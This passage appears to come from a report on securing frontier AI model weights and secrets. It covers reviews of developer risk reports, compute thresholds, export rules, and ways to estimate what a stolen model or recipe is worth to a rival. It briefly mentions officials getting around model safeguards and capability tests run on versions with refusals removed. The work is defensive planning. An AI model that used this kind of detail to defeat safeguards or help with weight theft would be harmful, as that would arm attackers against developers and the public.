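METR's other reviews suggest that it is willing to disagree with the companies that give it access. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report with access to non-public material, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on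 a private version of the August report and extensive other data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Reviewers can also tell readers that redacted information was not important to a report's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

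However, this reply depends on the reviewers' independence. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms for the November assessment were better because Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

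Even then, METR depended on the company's cooperation. Bot Mutiny reported that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

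Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but the criticism goes too far as a claim about what the public can learn, because METR has since published several conclusions that Anthropic had good reason to dislike. The more serious weakness of vetted review is that a few reviewers are a poor substitute for hundreds of independent readers, some of whom would notice errors that METR missed. Vetted review works best when the company keeps its redactions small and the reviewers can state how much each redaction matters.

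A developer can prepare for safety reviews by recording why it gives each asset its label. If the reason is commercial, a confidentiality agreement deals with most of the danger, and the developer seldom has a good reason to keep the material from a safety reviewer. If the material could help someone cause harm, every extra copy adds risk, so fewer reviewers should see it, preferably on the developer's own machines. A single test report may need both kinds of label, and part of it may need neither. The developer should label the steps that defeated a safeguard differently from the fact that it failed, because the steps could help an attacker and the fact usually could not.

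## Deciding which model weights need the strongest protection

To decide which model weights to protect most, a developer needs a way to rank its models by the damage a thief could do with them. Parameter count and training compute are popular measures because they require no experiments. Both are poor guides to danger, though training compute is still useful as a first filter.

### Why size and training compute are tempting

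A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Engineers choose how many a model will have before they start training it, and anyone with access to the file can check the count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor can also estimate this figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 2,000 A100s would take about 16 weeks to complete the training run.

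Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. Computation is also a hard measure to cheat, because a developer that uses less of it without improving its methods gets a weaker model.

The best argument for sorting models by training compute is that a company budgets for a large training run in advance, so it can have strong security ready on the first day. It can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the weights exist, and by then someone may already have copied them.

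More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors usually have more abilities, and more able models are usually more dangerous in the wrong hands. But each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Parameter count is an even cruder guide to how sensitive a model is, because it leaves out how much data the model was trained on. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Parameter count does roughly indicate file size, but file size affects which controls will work, not how sensitive the model is.

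### Where compute stops predicting danger

Some models are sparse, which means that they use only some of their parameters to process each token. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters in use. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, whereas training a model that used all trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁶. The two weight files are the same size, but a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the second model. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a sparse model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Alibaba reported that it outperformed QwQ-32B, a model from the previous month that uses all 32 billion of its parameters.

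Better data and training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Developers can, for example, remove duplicates from the training text or select its most useful parts. Hooker tracked the best models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that their average score rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Alibaba said in 2025 that its Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters could rival its own 72-billion-parameter model from September 2024. Alibaba announced 36 trillion tokens of training text for the newer model and 18 trillion for the older one. These figures imply that training the newer model took about a ninth of the computation.

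Some researchers correct for this with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A run of 10²⁵ operations with methods ten times as efficient as some baseline counts as 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better indicator of risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. A developer would have to estimate how efficient its own methods are, and an outside auditor could hardly check that estimate.

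Distillation lets a small model benefit from the computation used to train a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1. The small model solved 29 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o from the previous year. Counting only the small model's own training operations would leave out nearly all the computation behind this result.

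Training after the main run can also take very little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the computation for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) at typically less than 1 per cent of that used in the original training. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, an existing model with 32 billion parameters that they had trained further on 1,000 worked examples. This training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released the previous September as its most advanced reasoning model.

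Finally, a user can get better answers from a model by using more computation when it runs. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and let a second model choose the best. Liu and colleagues reported in February 2025 that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, helped in this way, outscored an older Llama model with 405 billion on two mathematics tests. This extra computation does not add to training compute, so *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a regulator's compute threshold could become as powerful as the models above it. Including the extra computation in the total would not solve the problem, because the total would then depend on how someone uses the model, and a developer deciding where to store a weight file does not know how much computation a thief would use to run it.

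The last three results come from mathematics, where a model can succeed by reasoning well from a few facts. On a test of graduate-level science questions, s1 scored about 60 per cent and o1-preview 73, while DeepSeek's small model scored 34 and GPT-4o 50. Someone planning a biological attack needs a lot of specialised knowledge, so a small model that has caught up in mathematics may still lag in the abilities that would put it in the top tier. A thief can partly make up for this by giving the model documents to read. Hooker points out that search tools and long inputs can add sensitive knowledge with little or no extra training.

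Judging models by compute can also make harmless ones look dangerous. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, one such model soon exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming clearly riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

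A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. If a developer used that threshold to define its top tier, the tier would fill up with models that were no longer exceptional.

### The US export rule of January 2025

The US government briefly used training compute as a legal test of which weights needed protection. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose weights are not public. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule required a licence to send closed weights anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies headquartered in the US or certain allied countries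 could use an exception for most destinations.

The rule attached security duties to those weights, much as a protection tier does. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists what data centres abroad had to do to store controlled weights under the main exceptions. They had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the data centre had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

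The rule also set a compute limit on fine-tuning. Approved data centres outside the US and the listed allied countries could not train a controlled model without permission, but they could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. Few fine-tuning runs would have exceeded this limit. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the original training compute, and the highest share they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. A data centre could have trained a controlled model extensively in a dangerous subject and stayed well within the limit.

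Open-weight models were exempt, since export controls cannot keep a file secret once anyone can download it. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the exempt models as those less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no published model was more advanced, the threshold for closed models would rise to that figure.

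This made sense, because stealing a closed model adds little if a better one is free. But the rule compared the models by compute, so it had the same weakness as the original line. Suppose the best open-weight model was very efficient and had been trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The line would have stayed at 10²⁶, and the rule would still have controlled a weaker closed model above it. A closed model trained with better methods could also have been far more dangerous than the best open-weight model but exempt because it had used less compute.

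In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

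Commerce has formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes restrictions on advanced chips and remote access to them, and the return of earlier licence requirements for chips. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not weights. A developer that plans to move closed weights abroad should therefore check the current control list to confirm that the entry for weights is gone.

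The US government has restricted models by name. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

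The White House also completed a voluntary review process in August for closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It did not plan to publish the details, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* found it unclear what counted as state of the art. Naming models avoids the errors of a compute threshold, but developers can't know before training which models the government will name. The June order is also a poor guide to protecting weights, because weak safeguards make a model riskier to offer to the public but hardly change what a skilled thief could do with the file.

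### Compute as a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds "as currently implemented" are shortsighted and likely to fail. Nobody had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over other numbers, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves each year with the range of models released, combined with an index of several performance measures.

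Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism misjudges what the thresholds are for. They think compute should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models' abilities should then determine which safeguards they need. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions if the developer could drop them when tests showed they were unnecessary. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls the thresholds a simple but imprecise way to preselect models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models may beat some larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers will therefore probably appear first in the largest training runs.

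For a company deciding how to protect its own weights, Heim and Koessler have the better case, provided that the filter can only raise a model's tier. Some of Hooker's objections matter less here than in regulation. For example, Hooker points out that two models with the same compute pose different risks if only one has had safety training, but this difference matters much less for stolen weights than for models that the public uses. Companies also have less reason to cheat on an internal filter than on a legal threshold, although a team that wants to avoid inconvenient security might still try.

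Hooker's objection to specific numbers is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A developer that wants to catch every model that could perform like an unimproved model of 10²⁶ operations should therefore set its filter at 10²⁶ divided by 20, or 5 × 10²⁴. Better training methods would lower that threshold every year, and eventually the filter would catch so many models that it would no longer save the security team any work.

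A more practical arrangement is to put any model from an unusually large training run in the top tier before training starts and keep it there until tests justify a lower one. Every new version, including those from smaller runs, gets at least a quick check of where it came from, what extra training it has had and whether its abilities have jumped. A small model distilled from the company's best one would fail this check even though training it took very little compute. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an automated process of this kind for every model in use inside a company, because versions made for research may otherwise never be evaluated.

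### Testing what a thief could do

To find out how dangerous a stolen model would be, a developer has to test it with its safeguards removed, because a thief could remove them. Testing the ordinary version mostly measures how well its refusals work, and a model that refuses 99 per cent of questions about weapons may still know the answers. A thief could also adapt the model to a dangerous task, since customising a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one, according to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy.

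The developer should therefore start with a version of the model that does not refuse and try to bring out as much dangerous ability as it can. It can fine-tune the model on relevant data, give it search and programming tools, and let it use a lot of computation on each answer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe AI risks, similarly aims to test models with extra computation at answer time and the kinds of supporting software others are likely to build around them. Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them. Poor performance on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the testers had only a few days.

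Next, the developer gives the best open-weight models the same tests with the same help. It has to fine-tune them just as carefully, or its own model will look more exceptional than it is. It should leave out rivals' closed models, because those companies can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, and nobody can do any of this to someone who holds the weights.

The difference between the two results is the basis for estimating marginal risk, which is the expected harm if someone steals the model minus the expected harm if nobody does.

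Test scores are only a proxy for harm, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the attacker gets one try at each, and success at one step does not affect the others. If an open-weight model lets the attacker succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time and the stolen model raises that to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the attack nearly triples, from about 12 per cent to about 36 per cent. Developers should therefore test models on long tasks as well as separate questions.

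The comparison also depends on the thief's alternatives. A foreign government may already have a private model as good as the one it could steal, while a criminal group may have nothing better than what it can download. Since the developer rarely knows what private models a government has, it should compare its model with public ones, which every attacker can get.

Some people object that judging each model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, lets standards slip gradually. If every company publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last open-weight one, each can say that it added little, yet together they may add a lot. This is a serious objection when a company is deciding which weights to publish. It is weaker when a company is deciding how well to protect weights it keeps secret, because stronger protection will not recall the models that others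 have published. It does apply to a company that publishes open-weight models itself, since each release becomes a reason to protect its older closed models less.

By this measure, marginal risk is usually highest for a company's unreleased models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before its planned release. The commentary argues that a rival country would have to steal newly trained models like this one to reach the leading edge instead of following a few months behind. Developers have also had the least time to test these models, which is another reason to start them in the top tier, even if their compute is unremarkable.

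### When an older model can move down or back up

A developer can move a model to a lower protection tier when open-weight models can do everything dangerous that it can do, but not merely because it is old or no longer sold. The developer should check each kind of danger separately, because an open-weight model may match the older one at hacking but be much less capable in biology, a difference that general benchmarks will not show.

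NTIA has advised the US government to monitor the capability gap between open and proprietary models, and to act when risk indicators cross thresholds set in advance. A developer can do the same for its own archived models. If it decides beforehand how small the gap must be before it relaxes protection, a team that wants cheaper storage cannot choose the figure after seeing the results. The developer should also require a margin for what its tests may have missed.

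Low marginal risk removes public harm as a reason to protect the weights, but the developer must still check whether they would reveal an architecture it uses today. The decision covers only the exact version the developer tested.

Once a developer has moved a model to a lower protection tier, new open-weight releases can only strengthen the case for leaving it there, because people keep their copies of published weights and the public baseline does not fall. But the case can weaken if someone finds a better way to prompt the model, fine-tune it or connect it to tools, and this reveals abilities that the original tests missed.

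*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how a model's performance improves with more computation at answer time, then levels off. A model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Researchers can raise that ceiling, but only with substantial work. A developer that tested an old model before researchers did this work might have mistaken the old ceiling for the limit of the model's abilities.

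Such a discovery does not always make a theft more harmful. If the technique works equally well on open-weight models, attackers can already use it, and stealing the old model still gains them little. The model needs to move back up when the technique helps it much more than it helps the public models. This could happen if the old model is much larger and knows many facts that it previously could not combine. Suppose a developer tests a model on long tasks in biology and gets these success rates:

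| Time of test | Developer's model | Best open-weight model | Difference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 60% | 25% | 35 points | Top |
| Eighteen months later | 62% | 64% | −2 points | Lower |
| After a new fine-tuning technique | 85% | 68% | 17 points | Top again |

Given what it knew, the developer was right to move the model to a lower tier at eighteen months, but it should not leave it there after the third test, even though the weights are the same.

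To catch such cases, the developer has to retest archived models when an important new technique for drawing out abilities appears. Google reassesses later versions of its released models if they have meaningful new capabilities, but that rule would not trigger a retest here because the archived model has not changed. Someone has to follow research on these techniques and decide which old models it might affect. The developer can start with its largest archived models and those closest to the dividing line, then test the others if the results are surprising.

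Moving a model back to a higher tier does not secure the copies made while it was in the lower one. Engineers may have put copies on ordinary servers, sent them to contractors or left them on laptops, and a thief may already have one. The company should therefore keep few copies even after a model moves down, and delete the model altogether if nobody needs it.

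## Estimating what a theft is worth to a rival

Marginal risk covers what a theft would do to the public, but a rival company or government usually wants a stolen asset to save money or time. A developer can estimate those savings using replacement compute and lead time. Replacement compute is the computation a rival would need to reproduce the asset without stealing it. Lead time is how much sooner the theft gives the rival a capability than its own work would. Both measures matter because a rival with plenty of chips may not care about saving $100 million but may care a great deal about gaining six months.

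### Replacement compute and lead time

For a trained model, the formula is:

replacement compute = (final training run + experiments and failed runs) ÷ efficiency gain since then

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the computation needed for the same result. The sums are easiest to do in dollars, with the price of computation held constant. Chips also get cheaper, so actual costs fall somewhat faster than this calculation shows.

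*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $500 million to match after eight months and $250 million after 16, excluding the cost of experiments.

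Valuing an insight takes a slightly different calculation. Suppose a developer has a private technique worth eight months of this progress, so that a rival who steals it can match a $1 billion run for $500 million. Without the technique, the rival could either spend another $500 million on a bigger run or pay for experiments to find the technique itself. The replacement compute is the cheaper of these two options. If the experiments would cost $80 million, the theft saves the rival $80 million of compute, and the main benefit is probably the time saved.

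If the stolen insight makes models cheaper to run, the rival saves money every month until the point when it would have learned the technique anyway.

That period is the lead time:

lead time = the shorter of (time until the rival would rediscover the asset, time until the asset is obsolete)

Lead time and shelf life are both measured from the theft. Lead time ends when the rival would have found the technique itself or when a better technique replaces it, whichever comes first. If the rival would have needed 14 months but a better technique appears after nine, the rival gains nine months. Shelf life ends in the same two ways, except that a discovery by anyone ends it. Developers have to estimate lead time separately for each rival, since a well-staffed competitor may be three months away from something that a smaller one would not find for two years.

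A technique worth eight months of algorithmic progress moves a rival forward by less than eight months if the rival is also increasing its computing power. The largest training runs have used about five times more computation each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If methods also become about three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a company keeping up with that pace gets a twofold improvement roughly every three months. The technique in the example therefore moves such a company forward by about three months. A rival that cannot buy more chips has to rely on better methods alone, so the same technique moves it forward by the full eight months.

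### How quickly a model gets cheaper to match

The eight-month figure is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Matching the $1 billion model after 16 months could therefore cost anywhere from $85 million to $460 million. They also warn that their method cannot give reliable results for short periods or single innovations. Even for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they could say only that it cut the computation needed by a factor of between 3 and 46.

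Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks how much less training computation later models needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists that paper's main result as a sixfold gain each year, and gives a best guess of tenfold when training after the main run is included. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed the gains from small experiments and got 2.1-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled three estimates for training with one of how fast models get cheaper to run, and got about 2.5-fold.

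| Source | What became more efficient | Gain per year | Cost of matching a $1 billion model after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | $270 million ($85–460 million) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | $370 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the main training run | 6× (2–50×) | $92 million ($5–400 million) |
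| Epoch AI | All training | 10× (2–50×) | $46 million ($5–400 million) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | $290 million ($70–570 million) |

The brackets give each source's own uncertainty range. Even the central figures in the last column differ eightfold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three halving times that agree more closely, at 8, 6 and 7.5 months. But the first comes from training, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the prices of running open models. Because the figures describe different things, their similarity does little to confirm any of them.

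A more basic problem is that these estimates are averages for the whole field, while a thief gets one company's methods. The Epoch AI newsletter's author, who worked on some of the estimates, concedes that one of them assumed every developer had equally good software at any given time. If that were true, no developer would have a software secret worth stealing. A critic has argued that dropping the assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

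The newsletter also mentions one comparison but discards it as an outlier. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival's model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computation. As a rate of progress, this implies an absurd gain of 5¹² per year. For valuing a theft, though, it may be more relevant than a rate of progress, because it compares two companies at nearly the same time. If the compute estimates are right and the two models were equally capable, it suggests that one developer's methods could cut another's training computation by as much as a factor of five.

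### When the gain depends on the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues raise a different objection to the simple halving rule. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much extra computation it needed. Most of the newer components cut computation by less than a factor of two. They also trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage in computation grew with the size of the run, from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one.

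They extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. Both are public, and every serious rival already uses them. Everything else they counted produced a gain of only 2.6 times over about six years, or 17 per cent a year. If that were the only progress still to come, the $1 billion model would cost about $810 million to match after 16 months, rather than $250 million.

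That is probably too high, because their sum leaves out improvements in data and in training after the main run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a small-scale test in which better data contributed more to progress between 2019 and 2025 than better model designs did. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from data, and notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Their evidence that some gains grow with scale is decent, but the exact share is uncertain.

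In their experiments, the changes together delivered a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the savings from the individual changes predicted 21.7 times. A developer that values five techniques separately and multiplies the results will therefore probably overstate what a thief gains by taking all five.

A developer can get a better estimate for its own insights than an industry average provides. It can train matched models with and without a technique at three or four sizes, record how much computation the technique saves at each size, and see whether the saving grows with size. Research teams often run such tests to decide whether to adopt a technique, so the security team may only have to ask for the results.

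### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

The formula's numerator is uncertain too, because companies rarely publish what they spent on experiments. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its model DeepSeek-V3 used $5.6 million worth of computation. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They estimated its total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

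The hardware estimate of $500 million is about 90 times the reported cost of the training run, but it overstates what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, research and answering users as well as training. The chips also remain useful after one model is finished. The cost of developing V3 is somewhere between the two figures, but nobody outside the company can say where.

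The $5.6 million figure is still useful because it is roughly what the run would cost someone who already had the recipe, the data and the chips. The rest is the cost of getting those things. Patel and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, which reduces the memory a model needs during a conversation, took a team several months of work and computation.

Experiments are also hard to do cheaply. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A rival may have to pay for large tests to find out which innovations still work at large scale. A stolen list of results would spare it that expense.

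A developer, unlike an outsider, can look up the cost of its experiments in its computing records. Adding that to the cost of the final training run gives an upper limit on what a rival would spend to match the model, since the rival can skip dead ends once products and papers have revealed what works. The cost of the final run alone is a lower limit. If the run cost $1 billion and the experiments $1.5 billion, then after 16 months at the eight-month halving rate, matching the model would cost a rival between $250 million and $625 million.

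### Forecasts of how far ahead a theft would put a rival

Lead time depends on how soon the rival would catch up anyway, and forecasters have disagreed widely about this. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American companies' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computation. He assumed that methods improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a factor of 10 takes around two years and a factor of 100 around four, so the estimate holds only if the secrets don't leak and no one else discovers them for that long.

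This estimate soon looked too high, at least for some techniques. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had comparable results. Patel and colleagues say this happened quickly because the approach was new and offered large gains for little computation. They expected the gaps between companies to widen as developers learned to scale it up. Four months is therefore a reasonable guess for an idea that is visible in a product and takes little computation to try, but too short for one that is neither.

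The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a race between a leading US company and its Chinese rival. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), splits RAND's security levels into one scale for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, the company must have the same chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information, whether code or plain text, from the past month.

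Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but the supplement's figures, 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, differ by a factor of two billion. The mistake understates the case for treating secrets and weights separately.

The forecast put the leading US company at level 3 for weights and level 2 for secrets at the end of 2026. The level for weights is consistent with the outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Dean also expected about 2,000 employees to have access to more than a tenth of the most valuable recent information by then, and 20 of them to be leaking it to the other side. That 1 per cent rate is an assumption, raised from a starting rate of 0.5 per cent that Dean considers roughly consistent with the rate of spying on the Manhattan Project.

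Some of the forecasts draw on polls at two security workshops. At the larger workshop, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. At the other, about ten participants gave an average estimate of 51 per cent for the chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. Polls of so few people, all attending AI security workshops, are weak evidence about the rate of spying.

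Dean assigns no money value to a theft, but the main scenario estimates the effect on research speed. In the scenario, China is about six months behind, and stealing the weights of a model called Agent-1 would raise its research speed by nearly 50 per cent. At 1.5 times its previous speed, China would do 18 months of algorithmic work in a year. The scenario attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms, so the theft would move China forward by about three extra months for each year it used the model.

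These numbers are the forecasters' judgements, and Agent-1 is fictional. But the reasoning also applies to real models, and it includes a benefit that replacement compute doesn't measure. A stolen model that can do AI research keeps adding to the thief's lead until the thief has an equally good model of its own. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate in October 2026. If AI caused most of that speed-up, this suggests that the effect could already be larger than in the scenario.

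The 10-kilobyte ranking is useful even to a developer that doubts the forecast. Each month, the heads of research could write down the 1,700 or so words that a rival would most like to read. This would take little effort and quickly show which insights the inventory lacks. The document would need top-tier protection.

### What the thief can use

Stolen information is worth less to someone who cannot act on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe has value only for an actor with enough computation, data and engineering talent to use it, though a poorly equipped thief could still sell it to a better-equipped actor or use it to fill a particular gap. A developer should therefore value the recipe by what it would be worth to the best-equipped likely buyer, even if a small criminal group is more likely to steal it.

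The fewer chips a rival has, the less it gains from a stolen training recipe. A recipe that halves the computation saves $500 million for a company that can afford a $1 billion run. A company with $100 million to spend would save at most $50 million, and perhaps much less if the recipe works best at large scale. If the recipe reduces computation only by a factor of 1.3 at the smaller scale, the company would spend $77 million instead of $100 million, saving $23 million.

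Lead time is longest for rivals with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues note that innovations with large benefits at scale can look modest in small tests, so a rival without many chips may never find them by itself. Such a rival can also do the least with a stolen technique today. The theft is most dangerous when the rival is short of chips now but expects to have many more while the technique is still valuable.

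The value of a theft also depends on the kind of chips the rival has. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The H800, which Nvidia made to comply with export controls, computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A recipe that depends on fast links between chips would need reworking before it ran well on H800s.

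A rival that steals a recipe without the data may miss much of the benefit, particularly if better data accounts for most recent progress. It also needs people who can adapt the recipe to its own systems. A small staff may still be capable of this. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees at the time, and reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

The time the thief spends on this work shortens the lead time. If a technique would stay ahead for nine months and the thief needs four to rebuild it, the thief benefits for five. A technique that would stay ahead for only three months would be worth nothing to the same thief. Weights need far less adaptation, so a developer should subtract little or nothing for them.

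### What the rival can get without stealing

A theft is worth no more to a rival than it would cost to get the same thing another way. If the rival could learn a technique by hiring someone for $10 million, stealing the documents saves it about $10 million and some months of recruitment, whatever the technique cost to develop. Aschenbrenner worried in 2024 that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to a researcher with all the secrets. A secret that halves the cost of a $1 billion training run would save the company $500 million, five times that offer.

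Published work is the easiest substitute for stolen information to get. DeepSeek released its memory-saving technique with a model in May 2024, and Patel and colleagues expected that Western companies would almost immediately copy any improvement DeepSeek published. Stealing DeepSeek's internal documents on the technique might still reveal failed attempts and implementation details, but the idea was already public.

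If customers can use a model, a rival's most important alternative to stealing its weights is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't prevent this, because the rival doesn't need access to them. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had trained partly on data from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid.

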